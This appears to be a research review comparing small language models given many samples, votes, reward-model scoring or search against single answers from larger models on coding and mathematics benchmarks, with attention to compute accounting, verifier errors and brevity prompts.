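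Hassid and colleagues also tested the larger models with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and usually gives a better single answer. On these two benchmarks, the small models with several attempts still performed as well or better.

On APPS, the 13B model was the best or close to the best at almost all budgets, while the 7B model kept up only at small ones. Hassid and colleagues suggest that problems of a given difficulty may require a minimum model size. The next table shows approximately how many samples each small model needs to match the coverage of four samples from the 70B model. I interpolated these numbers from their published coverage figures. The last two rows show how many samples the budget allows each small model.

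| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed on HumanEval | 24 | 12 |
| Needed on MBPP | 26 | 15 |
| Needed on APPS, introductory | 110 | 20 |
| Needed on APPS, interview | 100 | 20 |
| Needed on APPS, competition | 85 | 14 |
| Affordable with the same FLOPs | 41 | 21 |
| Affordable in the same time | 56 | 33 |

The 7B model has more samples than it needs on the two easier benchmarks but far too few on APPS. The 13B model has enough on every benchmark, though when the budget is measured in FLOPs, it has only about one more than it needs on the introductory and interview problems. On the competition problems, Hassid and colleagues report that it leads the 70B model by about 5 points for equal time. The lead appears slightly smaller in their detailed figures, where 128 samples from the 13B model solved 14.4% of the problems and 16 samples from the 70B model, which took about as long, solved 11.1%.

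The minimum size therefore depends more on compute than on ability. With 500 samples, the 7B model solved 11.6% of the competition problems, slightly more than the 70B model did with 16, but it used three times the FLOPs. If one sample from the large model is worth $m$ samples from the small one and takes as much compute as $K$ of them, the small model is the better choice when $m$ is less than $K$. Harder problems raise $m$ but barely change $K$.

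Hassid and colleagues count the compute for processing the prompt again with every sample, which lowers $K$. If the prompt were processed once for all samples, and were six times as long as the answer, the 7B model could generate about 98 samples instead of 41. That would bring it roughly level with the 70B model on APPS at this budget. At larger budgets, the prompt takes up a smaller share of the compute, so the benefit shrinks.

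The model size a task requires also depends on training. *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025) tested models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 solved 63.6% of the problems within three attempts, while a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size solved 23.9%. Some smaller models solved fewer than 11%.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

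Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. They used two collections of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and MATH, and two tasks with automatic checkers, MiniF2F-MATH and CodeContests. MiniF2F-MATH contains 130 problems restated in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They used 140 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems with tests. Their FLOPs count includes attention.

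When both models had the same FLOPs budget, the 8B model always had higher coverage than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70B model was almost always better on CodeContests.

The MiniF2F-MATH result is the most useful of the three wins because Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a user can identify a correct proof whenever one is among the samples, and accuracy equals coverage. The result applies only to short proofs, since Brown and colleagues stopped each attempt at 200 tokens. On GSM8K and MATH, a user would already need to know the answer to find the successful sample, so coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy.

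The CodeContests result fits the pattern on APPS. Even 10,000 samples may not get a weak model far on such problems. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none, which Brown and colleagues attribute to training on less code.

They also noticed that coverage curves for models of one family have nearly the same shape when the number of samples is on a logarithmic axis. A smaller model's curve is just further to the right, so $m$ is about the same at every budget. If that were exactly true, the same model would win at every budget, which would explain why their curves so rarely cross.

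In Hassid and colleagues' HumanEval figures, the number of 7B samples needed to match each 70B sample rises with the sampling budget. One sample from the 70B model matches about 3.5 from the 7B model, but 64 match about 420, or 6.6 each. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted HumanEval coverage against training compute and the number of samples, and similarly found that extra samples reduced failures faster for models with more training compute. A large model might therefore overtake a small one at very high budgets. Hassid and colleagues leave this open because they could not generate enough samples to test it.

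### How coverage grows with the number of samples

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their coverage curves. Written with two positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which differ between models and tasks, coverage $c$ after $k$ samples is

$$c \approx \exp(-\alpha k^{-\beta}).$$

The fit is sometimes poor, as it clearly is for the 8B model on MiniF2F-MATH. When coverage is high, $\alpha k^{-\beta}$ is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so halving that share takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many samples. That is four times as many if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 32 times as many if it is 0.2.

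This progress is slower than repeated attempts at a single problem would suggest. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. At $p = 0.01$, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the average failure rate over a benchmark falls slowly because some problems have a tiny $p$ and stay unsolved long after the rest. They proved that the formula holds for large $k$ if the density of problems near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{\beta-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then.

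By the same reasoning, a developer can forecast coverage with less compute by drawing a moderate number of samples, fitting a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems, and calculating the coverage curve from that distribution. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated $\beta$ this way with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than by fitting the coverage curve directly. Before drawing thousands of samples, a developer could use this method to judge whether a small model is likely to catch up.

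### When tests accept wrong programs

Unit tests try a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP. They took programs that passed the original tests and ran them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. These programs failed the added tests more often when they came from weaker models, and the pattern held across several model families.

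False passes set a limit that no budget can lift. Suppose that 20% of a small model's programs are right, 5% are wrong but pass, and 75% fail. A user who resamples until a program passes will get a right one 80% of the time, however many attempts that takes. A large model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt remains out of reach. In general, the small model can't catch up if

$$P_{\text{large}}(\text{right}) > P_{\text{small}}(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}).$$

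Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o for this reason, even with unlimited samples.

This weakens the evidence from Hassid and colleagues, who used the same tests to choose a program and to score it. Their small models had the largest leads on HumanEval and MBPP, where Stroebl and colleagues found the false passes, so some of that lead is probably not real, though it is unlikely to disappear entirely. Code Llama 70B passed the HumanEval tests with only 46.7% of its single samples, so with enough attempts the 7B model would still do better if about half of its passing programs were correct.

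Extra attempts can do harm if a wrong program that passes the check, called a false pass, does serious damage. Easy problems are solved within the first few attempts. The remaining problems are harder, so a program that passes later is more likely to be a false pass. Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false pass as a loss of 4. With those values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for computation.

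Tests also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the known correct Python solutions to 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of them at least one solution failed the tests. Such errors do less damage, because the model can usually try again, but they raise the number of samples it needs.

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues in which a model must edit a codebase. They ran every model with the same agent software, making five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and one with each of two more expensive models.

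| Model (2024) | Attempts | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The models and prices date from 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their two models, so this compares cheap and expensive models rather than small and large ones. DeepSeek and Claude differ by only nine solved issues, which could be chance, but their costs differ nearly fivefold. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56%, which would cost about $540 at the same price per attempt.

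These scores depend on using the tests that define success to choose among the attempts, but a developer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. The tests for 34 of the 300 issues were also unreliable, sometimes passing and sometimes failing the same solution, so Brown and colleagues ran them 11 times and took the majority result. Leaving out those 34 issues did not change the overall trend.

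### Choosing code without tests

An editor that suggests the next few lines of a program usually has no tests to run. Hassid and colleagues looked at this case by ranking 2,000 samples per problem from Code Llama 7B. The score for each program was the average log-probability that a model gave its tokens, and each of the four Code Llama sizes took a turn as the ranking model. If $k$ programs are drawn at random from $n$ ranked ones, the chance that the top-ranked program among them is right is

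$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \binom{n-i}{k-1}\, s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the program ranked $i$-th is right and 0 otherwise. The binomial inside the sum counts the groups in which program $i$ comes first, because the other $k-1$ must all rank below it.

When the 7B model ranked its own samples, the top-ranked program was better than its greedy answer, and larger models were better at ranking. With the same inference budget, however, one greedy answer from a larger model consistently beat the top-ranked program from the 7B model. Adding LEVER, a model trained to recognise correct programs, made no difference, probably because it normally relies on the results of running the code.

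Brown and colleagues found a similar gap on MATH. As the 8B model went from 100 to 10,000 samples, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best accuracy from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, since a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common. They also read 105 of the 8B model's correct GSM8K solutions and judged the reasoning sound in 96, so the correct answers were seldom lucky guesses and a better selection method would have sound solutions to choose from.

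When code lacks tests, a model can write them. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), an 8B model wrote tests, and the results were used to choose which program to keep. This improved Llama 3 8B by 18.4% on HumanEval+ and Llama 3 70B by 5.0%. The smaller model gained more, but the two were not compared at equal compute, and writing and running the tests also takes compute.

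The most direct recent test without a checker is a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Can Repeated Sampling Help Smaller Language Models Outperform Larger Models* (Li, 2026). It compared the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on CrossCodeEval, where a model completes a line of code using excerpts from other files in the same project. The budget was the time the 32B model took for one answer, which was enough for seven samples from the 7B model in Python and six in C#. The 7B model's final answer was the sample with the highest average log-probability.

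Li scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their characters matched the reference, and averaged the scores over ten groups of 150 tasks for each language.

| Language | 32B, one answer | 7B, selected answer | 7B, best sample | Time used by 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.413 | 94% |
| C# | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.547 | 80% |

The 7B model's lead in Python was consistent, with a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.055. In C#, the interval ran from −0.004 to 0.020, so the two models were about equal. The best-sample column gives the scores from choosing samples with the reference answer, and it shows that the selection method fell well short of the best quality available.

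Li's Python result appears to contradict Hassid and colleagues, whose 7B model did worse than the larger model without tests. The way compute was measured probably doesn't explain the difference. With a 2,000-token prompt and a ten-token answer, the FLOPs for one 32B answer would be enough for more than 700 samples from the 7B model if the prompt were processed only once for all of them. The 7B model also ran on one A100 chip, while the 32B model used four.

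The quality measure is a bigger concern. Both models wrote only ten tokens, and how closely their output resembles the reference may not show whether the code works. Hassid and colleagues ran whole programs, where any mistake counts as failure.

Li also didn't measure the score of a single answer from the 7B model, so the effect of resampling is unknown. Larger models in this family are not always better at such tasks. *SynConfRoute* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in code, with one attempt each. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B passed the tests 64.7% of the time, the 32B version 64.8% and the 7B version only 54.0%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active, passed 41.1% of the time, probably because it was trained for agents rather than for filling gaps. Some or all of the 7B model's lead in Li's experiment may therefore come from the task rather than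 from resampling. Scoring a single 7B answer on the same lines of code would show how much.

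## Mathematics problems settled by voting or a reward model

A mathematics problem often has a short answer, such as a number, but a user with no known answer to check against has to rely on a vote or a reward model, and both sometimes select a wrong answer. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, small models often beat larger ones when answers were selected by these methods, but most of the wins by large margins relied on a reward model whose computation the researchers left out of the budget.

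### The best model size grows with the budget

Wu and colleagues trained five Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to solve the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They drew more and more samples from each model and took a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. Errors fell steadily and then levelled off. Small models did best at budgets of $2^{41}$ and $2^{44}$ FLOPs (about 2.2 and 17.6 trillion). At larger budgets their accuracy had reached saturation, and larger models overtook them. For a budget $C$ and the best number of parameters $N$, Wu and colleagues fitted

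$$\log_{10} C = 1.19 \log_{10} N + 2.03.$$

The fit gives a best size of about 0.5 billion parameters at $2^{41}$ FLOPs, 2.7 billion at $2^{44}$ and 15 billion at $2^{47}$, the last being slightly larger than any model tested. If solutions have the same length at every size, the best use of ten times the budget is a model about seven times as large and only 1.4 times as many samples.

They also compared the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, on MATH500, 500 competition problems from MATH. With weighted voting, the 7B model did better until it had drawn about 128 samples, which took as much compute as 26 from the 34B model. Across their methods, the 7B model needed about half the FLOPs of the 34B model to reach a similar accuracy.

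### Why voting stops helping

Wu and colleagues proved that majority voting has a limit. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that one sample for question $i$ ends in the answer $y$, whatever the reasoning before it. For $m$ questions with right answers $y_i$, the accuracy of a vote among $n$ samples almost surely converges:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \text{acc}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_i = \arg\max_y\, p_i(y)\,\big].$$

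The term in the sum is 1 if the right answer is the model's single most probable answer, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose right answer is the most probable one. The expected gap is at most a constant times $c^{-n}$ for some $c > 1$, so it shrinks exponentially with $n$.

The proof tracks the most probable answer's lead in votes over its closest rival. Each sample changes this lead by +1, −1 or 0, and by $\delta$ on average, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two answers' probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the rival is level or ahead after $n$ samples is at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. Multiplying this by the number of possible answers, which is finite because answers have a maximum length, gives a bound on the chance that any rival wins. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of samples needed for the same bound.

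Two invented questions illustrate this. On the first, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest spread over many other answers. The table shows how often a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Right answer at 40% | Right answer at 30%, wrong one at 45% | Average of the two |
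|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 62% | 29% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With ten samples, coverage on the 30% question is already 97%, so the right answer is nearly always among the samples but loses the vote. This could explain why voting on MATH stalled at about 41% while coverage climbed to 98%, as described in the previous section. The average falls slightly at the end, from 51% to 50%, because accuracy on the 30% question keeps falling after accuracy on the other question has nearly reached 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) identifies the same mechanism behind cases in which real accuracy declines with more samples.

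Voting can still raise accuracy substantially before it reaches its limit. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), voting among 32 samples raised a small model's accuracy on 200 MATH500 problems from 59% to 67.5%, with a 95% interval of 4 to 13 points for the gain. It made no clear difference to long written answers.

To get past the limit, a user has to change the probabilities, not just draw more samples. One way is to vary the prompt, which *Alignment-Dependent Inference in Small Language Models via Budgeted Marginalization over Contextual Priors* found can make the right answer more or less dominant, depending on the task. Another is to weight each vote by a reward model's score. Wu and colleagues proved that a weighted vote converges to the answer whose probability multiplied by its average score is highest. On the question where the right answer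 has a probability of 30% and a wrong one has 45%, the right answer wins only if its solutions score on average more than 1.5 times as high as the wrong answer's. Wu and colleagues suggest informally that any reward model better than random raises the limit, but if the model scored right solutions only 1.2 times as high, the right answer to this question would still lose.

### Searching with REBASE

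A reward model can also guide the writing itself. Wu and colleagues designed a search method called REBASE, short for "reward balanced search", which gives more continuations to promising partial solutions. To produce $N$ solutions, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes $N$ versions of the first step.
2. The reward model scores each partial solution.
3. REBASE sets aside any finished solutions and subtracts their number from the budget, leaving $B$ continuations.
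4. It gives partial solution $j$, with score $R_j$, a number of continuations equal to
$$W_j = \text{round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right), \quad T = 0.1.$$
5. The language model writes those next steps, and the process repeats from step 2 until $N$ solutions are complete. A vote or the highest score then decides the answer.

When REBASE has 16 continuations to divide among partial solutions that the reward model scores at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it gives them 11, 4 and 1. It drops most weak partial solutions early but keeps a few in case the reward model is wrong.

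On MATH500, Llemma 7B reached 46.8% with 32 REBASE solutions, slightly more than the 45.5% it reached with 256 ordinary samples, which took seven times the compute. REBASE did better than ordinary sampling on the harder problems and about as well on the easier ones. Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that evaluates a partial solution by trying out continuations, did worse than ordinary sampling at every budget because it spent so many tokens on those continuations.

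### The cost of the reward model

Wu and colleagues used the same 34B reward model in every experiment but left its compute out of their FLOPs figures, so a plain vote and a weighted vote are listed with the same FLOPs. A 34B model needs almost five times as much compute to read a solution as a 7B model needs to write it. The last column of the table adds the compute needed for the reward model to read every token once.

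| Llemma model and method | Solutions | MATH500 accuracy | Trillion FLOPs, writing only | Trillion FLOPs, with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain vote | 32 | 41.0% | 125 | 125 |
| 34B, plain vote | 8 | 39.9% | 152 | 152 |
| 7B, weighted vote | 32 | 43.5% | 125 | 734 |
| 34B, weighted vote | 8 | 41.0% | 152 | 305 |
| 7B, REBASE and weighted vote | 32 | 46.8% | 148 | 867 |
| 34B, REBASE and weighted vote | 8 | 42.9% | 177 | 354 |
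| 34B, REBASE and weighted vote | 32 | 49.2% | 708 | 1,416 |

If only the compute for writing solutions is counted, the 7B model with REBASE is almost four points ahead of the 34B model and uses slightly less compute. Scoring the solutions brings its total to 867 trillion FLOPs, enough for about 20 solutions from the 34B model. Interpolating between the last two rows gives the 34B model about 47% with that much compute, level with the 7B model.

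The omission matters most for the smallest Pythia models. With $2^{41}$ FLOPs, the 410-million-parameter model can write about 2,700 tokens. The reward model needs about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs to read them, which is more than the whole $2^{47}$ budget. The finding that tiny models are best on tiny budgets therefore applies only if scoring is free. (Reading is faster than writing, so the penalty in time would be smaller, and memory traffic would change the comparison again.)

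Plain voting is the cleanest test because it needs no reward model, and its results are mixed. The 7B model led by 1.1 points on MATH500, or about five questions, but on GSM8K the 34B model scored 84.3% and the 7B model 80.0% at similar budgets. Adding the reward model, whose compute was not counted in the budget, raised the 7B model's GSM8K score by 5.4 points and the 34B model's by only 1.7.

### Easy and hard questions

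Whether extra attempts can replace a larger model also depends on how hard the question is for the small one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times as large. Google has not published the parameter counts. They sorted the MATH500 problems into five equal groups by how many of the small model's 2,048 samples per problem were right. The small model then either searched with a reward model or, after extra training, revised its own answers. The large model answered each question once, taking the most likely token at each step.

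Unlike the other studies here, theirs put training into the budget. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference. If the large model has $M$ times as many parameters, and $R$ is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of training tokens, equal total compute allows the small model

$$M + \frac{3}{R}(M-1)$$

times its normal inference compute. With $M = 14$, the three ratios they tested give very different allowances:

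| Inference tokens per training token (R) | Inference compute for the small model, relative to one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |
| Training not counted | 14 times |

When $R$ was low, the small model generally won on easy and medium questions and sometimes on hard ones. At $R = 22$ it still won on easy questions, but the large model was better on hard ones. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method helped the small model much. The $R = 22$ case is the relevant one for choosing between two existing models, because the small model's allowance there is close to the 14 times it would get under a pure inference budget. Many of its other wins come from credit for training compute it didn't use.

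Snell and colleagues also chose the search or revision method separately for each difficulty group, which let them match ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples they drew per question to estimate its difficulty, eight times their largest search budget of 256. They acknowledge the omission and suggest that a system could reuse those samples in its search or learn to predict difficulty directly.

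### A 3B model against a 405B model

The most striking claim came from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on MATH500 and on AIME24, which has 30 harder competition problems. Each model used a single answer, a majority vote, or the best of several search methods guided by a reward model. Most experiments used budgets of up to 256 samples. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems answered correctly.

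| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Reward model and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

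In the main comparison, the 3B Llama model scored 75.6% on MATH500 against 71.4% for the 405B model, and solved nine AIME24 problems against seven. The 1B model needed 512 samples to beat the 405B model on MATH500, and did so by four questions. With 512 samples, it solved three AIME24 problems. It also needed a 32B model to extract its answers, because it often failed to put them in the requested format.

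The reward model made the difference, because with voting alone even the 8B Llama model scored below a single answer from the 405B model. The Llama comparison was also uneven, since Liu and colleagues let the largest Llama models answer only once, which is why two cells in the 405B row are empty. Every Qwen model got the same help, and the 72B model scored highest in all three settings. Its lead over the 7B model shrank from 7 points with one answer to 3.6 with voting and 0.8 with search.

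The 7B model achieved that near tie, at 91.0%, with a 72B reward model, so it used far more than a tenth of the compute. Generating a token with the 7B model and scoring it with the 72B reward model takes slightly more compute than generating one with the 72B model and not scoring it. If both generators use that reward model, the 72B generator's run takes 1.8 times as much compute per token. With a 7B reward model, the 7B model scored 88.0%, only 0.8 points above the 72B model's majority vote, but used much less compute per token.

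Liu and colleagues reported $3.07 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs for the 3B model and $4.25 \times 10^{17}$ for the 405B model in their main comparisons. They calculated these figures as Snell and colleagues did, with a formula that covers only the model that writes the answers. If these figures also leave out the reward model, the 3B model wrote about 51 million tokens, nearly 100 times as many as the 405B model. Even a 7B reward model reading those tokens once would raise the total to about $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or 2.4 times the FLOPs used to write the 405B model's answers.

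Another comparison appears to overstate the larger model's inference compute. A 7B model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 beat R1 on AIME24, by 83.3% to 79.8%, with a listed $8.15 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs of inference against R1's $4.03 \times 10^{18}$. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Its listed training compute, $5.96 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, is what the usual formula gives for all 671 billion, so the inference figure appears to count them all too. If only active parameters are counted, R1 used about $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, and the small model used almost four times as much, even without the compute for scoring its answers.

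In later work, the large model does better when the budget is tight. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the best arrangement of an 8B model was about 13% less accurate than one step-by-step answer from a 70B model of the same family using the same compute. According to the paper, compressing the models' parameters may have hurt the 8B model more.

Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the best choice depends on the budget. The study used stored MATH samples from Llama 3 8B and 70B and a simulated verifier whose calls counted towards the budget. A budget equal to four samples from the 8B model was too small for a 70B answer, but three verified 8B samples got 36% of the problems right. At large budgets, always using the strongest model was close to optimal. This agrees with the Pythia experiments, although a real reward model might make different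 errors from a simulated one.

### When the reward model is wrong

The results above used reward models that suited the task, and others did much worse. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama 3.1 8B with two older families of reward models, search often scored below a plain majority vote. They found that reward models transfer poorly to the outputs of language models they were not trained on. Some also give higher scores to longer steps and others to shorter ones, so one reward model led to nearly twice as many tokens as another for the same nominal number of samples.

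In one of their examples, the task is to find the side $DE$ of a right-angled triangle in which $\sin D = 0.7$ and $EF = 7$. The language model mistook $DE$ for the longest side and answered 10, but the correct length is $\sqrt{51}$, or about 7.1. The reward model gave the final answer a score of 0.99.

A search that maximises a reward model's scores will find more of the model's errors. Snell and colleagues saw this with beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. On easy questions, it became less accurate as its budget grew. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The most powerful search they tried, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, was generally the least accurate for the compute it used.

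Stroebl and colleagues showed that wrong programs which pass their tests put a ceiling on resampling, and Iyengar gives a formula that applies to mathematics too. Suppose a share $p$ of the samples is right, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system returns a random accepted answer, its accuracy on that question can never exceed

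$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to a question where 30% of samples are correct, using error rates from Iyengar and from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors.

| Verifier | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight language models acting as judges | 93% | 51% | 44% |
| A language model used as verifier | 84% | 34% | 52% |
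| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised reward model | 61% | 2% | 93% |

The strictest verifier has by far the highest ceiling, even though it rejects four in ten correct answers. Its figures come from tests that used artificially corrupted solutions, whose errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. In Iyengar's MATH500 data, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and replacing one judgement with the majority of nine changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A combined score from many judges and reward models did much better on MATH500, at 86–93%, but did worse than a single judge on GPQA.

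Newer methods try to rely less on any one score. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes one step at a time, and the method accepts each step with a probability that depends on one estimate of whether the step is correct and another of whether the solution can still succeed. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions independently and takes a majority vote. This was more accurate on average than weighted voting or beam search, and it generated fewer tokens. But the main experiment paired a 1.5B generator with two 7B verifiers. Even if the 24 layers that are identical in both verifiers, out of 28 in each, are run only once, scoring a token takes about five times as much compute as generating it.

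Scoring can take much less compute than that. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), scoring 32 solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME took 2% of the compute used to write them. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier that reads the internal values the language model has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the text again. It has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7B reward model and matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K with the larger of the four generators tested. The 7B reward model was still more accurate with the smaller generators, where saving compute on scoring would most help a small model beat a larger one.

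## Short benchmark questions answered once: the effect of long-winded replies

In the experiments so far, small models made up for weaker individual answers by answering each question many times. When each model answers a short question only once, larger models usually do better. However, Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models were right more often on a minority of questions, and attributed this to the large models' long replies. If that is correct, asking a large model to write less would reduce the compute it uses and make it more accurate.

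### The 115 questions on which small models led

Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024, on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. GSM8K has math word problems, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM have multiple-choice questions on school science, everyday knowledge and exam-level science, respectively. Each model answered each question once, taking the most likely token at every step. Hakim called models with at most 10 billion parameters small and those with at least 70 billion large.

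The small models were more accurate than the large models by more than 5 points on 115 questions (7.7%), with an average lead of 28.4 points. The large models led by more than 5 points on 715 questions. On the rest, the two groups scored about the same, or almost all the models were right, or almost all were wrong.

Hakim then gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models with three prompts. The ordinary prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt asked for under 50 words on mathematics questions, ten words on BoolQ, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. The third prompt asked for only the answer.

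| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Small models' lead (points) | Median reply from large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and cut the small models' lead by two thirds. The effect varied a lot between benchmarks:

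| Benchmark | Questions on which small models led | Lead with ordinary prompt | Lead with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 of 300 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 of 300 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 of 300 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 of 300 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 of 285 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

The large models moved ahead on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, but these two reversals involve only 24 questions, and a lead of 7.7 points on 13 questions is a lead of one question. About three quarters of the overall change came from ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA.

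Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much and introduce errors as they go. With the ordinary prompt, their replies averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. But the reply lengths on BoolQ fit this explanation poorly. BoolQ was the only benchmark where replies were significantly longer on questions that small models answered better (121 tokens, against 104 on other questions), and the only one where asking for brevity didn't help.

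### How many such questions chance would produce

Hakim chose the 115 questions because small models had done better than large ones on them. Some of that lead must be luck, so it should shrink when the models are measured again.

Luck still affects whether a model answers correctly when it always takes the most likely token, because small changes can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less, but on up to 23% of questions the most common verdict across the wordings differed from the verdict on the original.

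The same prompt can produce different answers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, varied the maximum reply length for four models. They found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a right answer under one limit and a wrong answer under a higher one. They attribute this to overthinking, but the prompts did not mention the limit and the models chose the most likely token at every step, so a reply that finished under the lower limit should have been the same under the higher one. Differences between runs or between hosting companies' servers seem a likelier cause. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also had models choose the most likely token at every step, and found that switching the software that computes attention changed the text of 39% to 55% of replies.

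The number of chance reversals depends on how many models are in each group, and Hakim gives two versions of these group sizes. The appendix text puts 10 models in the small group and 11 in the large one, but the list of models has 19 with at most 10 billion parameters and four with 70 billion or more. The table shows how many of 1,485 questions would appear to favour small models by more than 5 points if large models were 10 points more likely to be right on every question. It assumes that models err independently, and it leaves out questions that at least 90% of models get right, as Hakim did.

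| True chance of a right answer, small and large models | 19 small, 4 large | 10 small, 11 large |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 95% | 125 questions | 60 questions |
| 70% and 80% | 325 questions | 360 questions |
| 50% and 60% | 425 questions | 385 questions |

Chance could therefore have produced all 115 questions even if none of them truly favours small models, though it may not have. The real number of chance reversals is probably lower than the middle and bottom rows suggest, because benchmarks contain many questions that are easier than any in the table and models within a group differ in ability.

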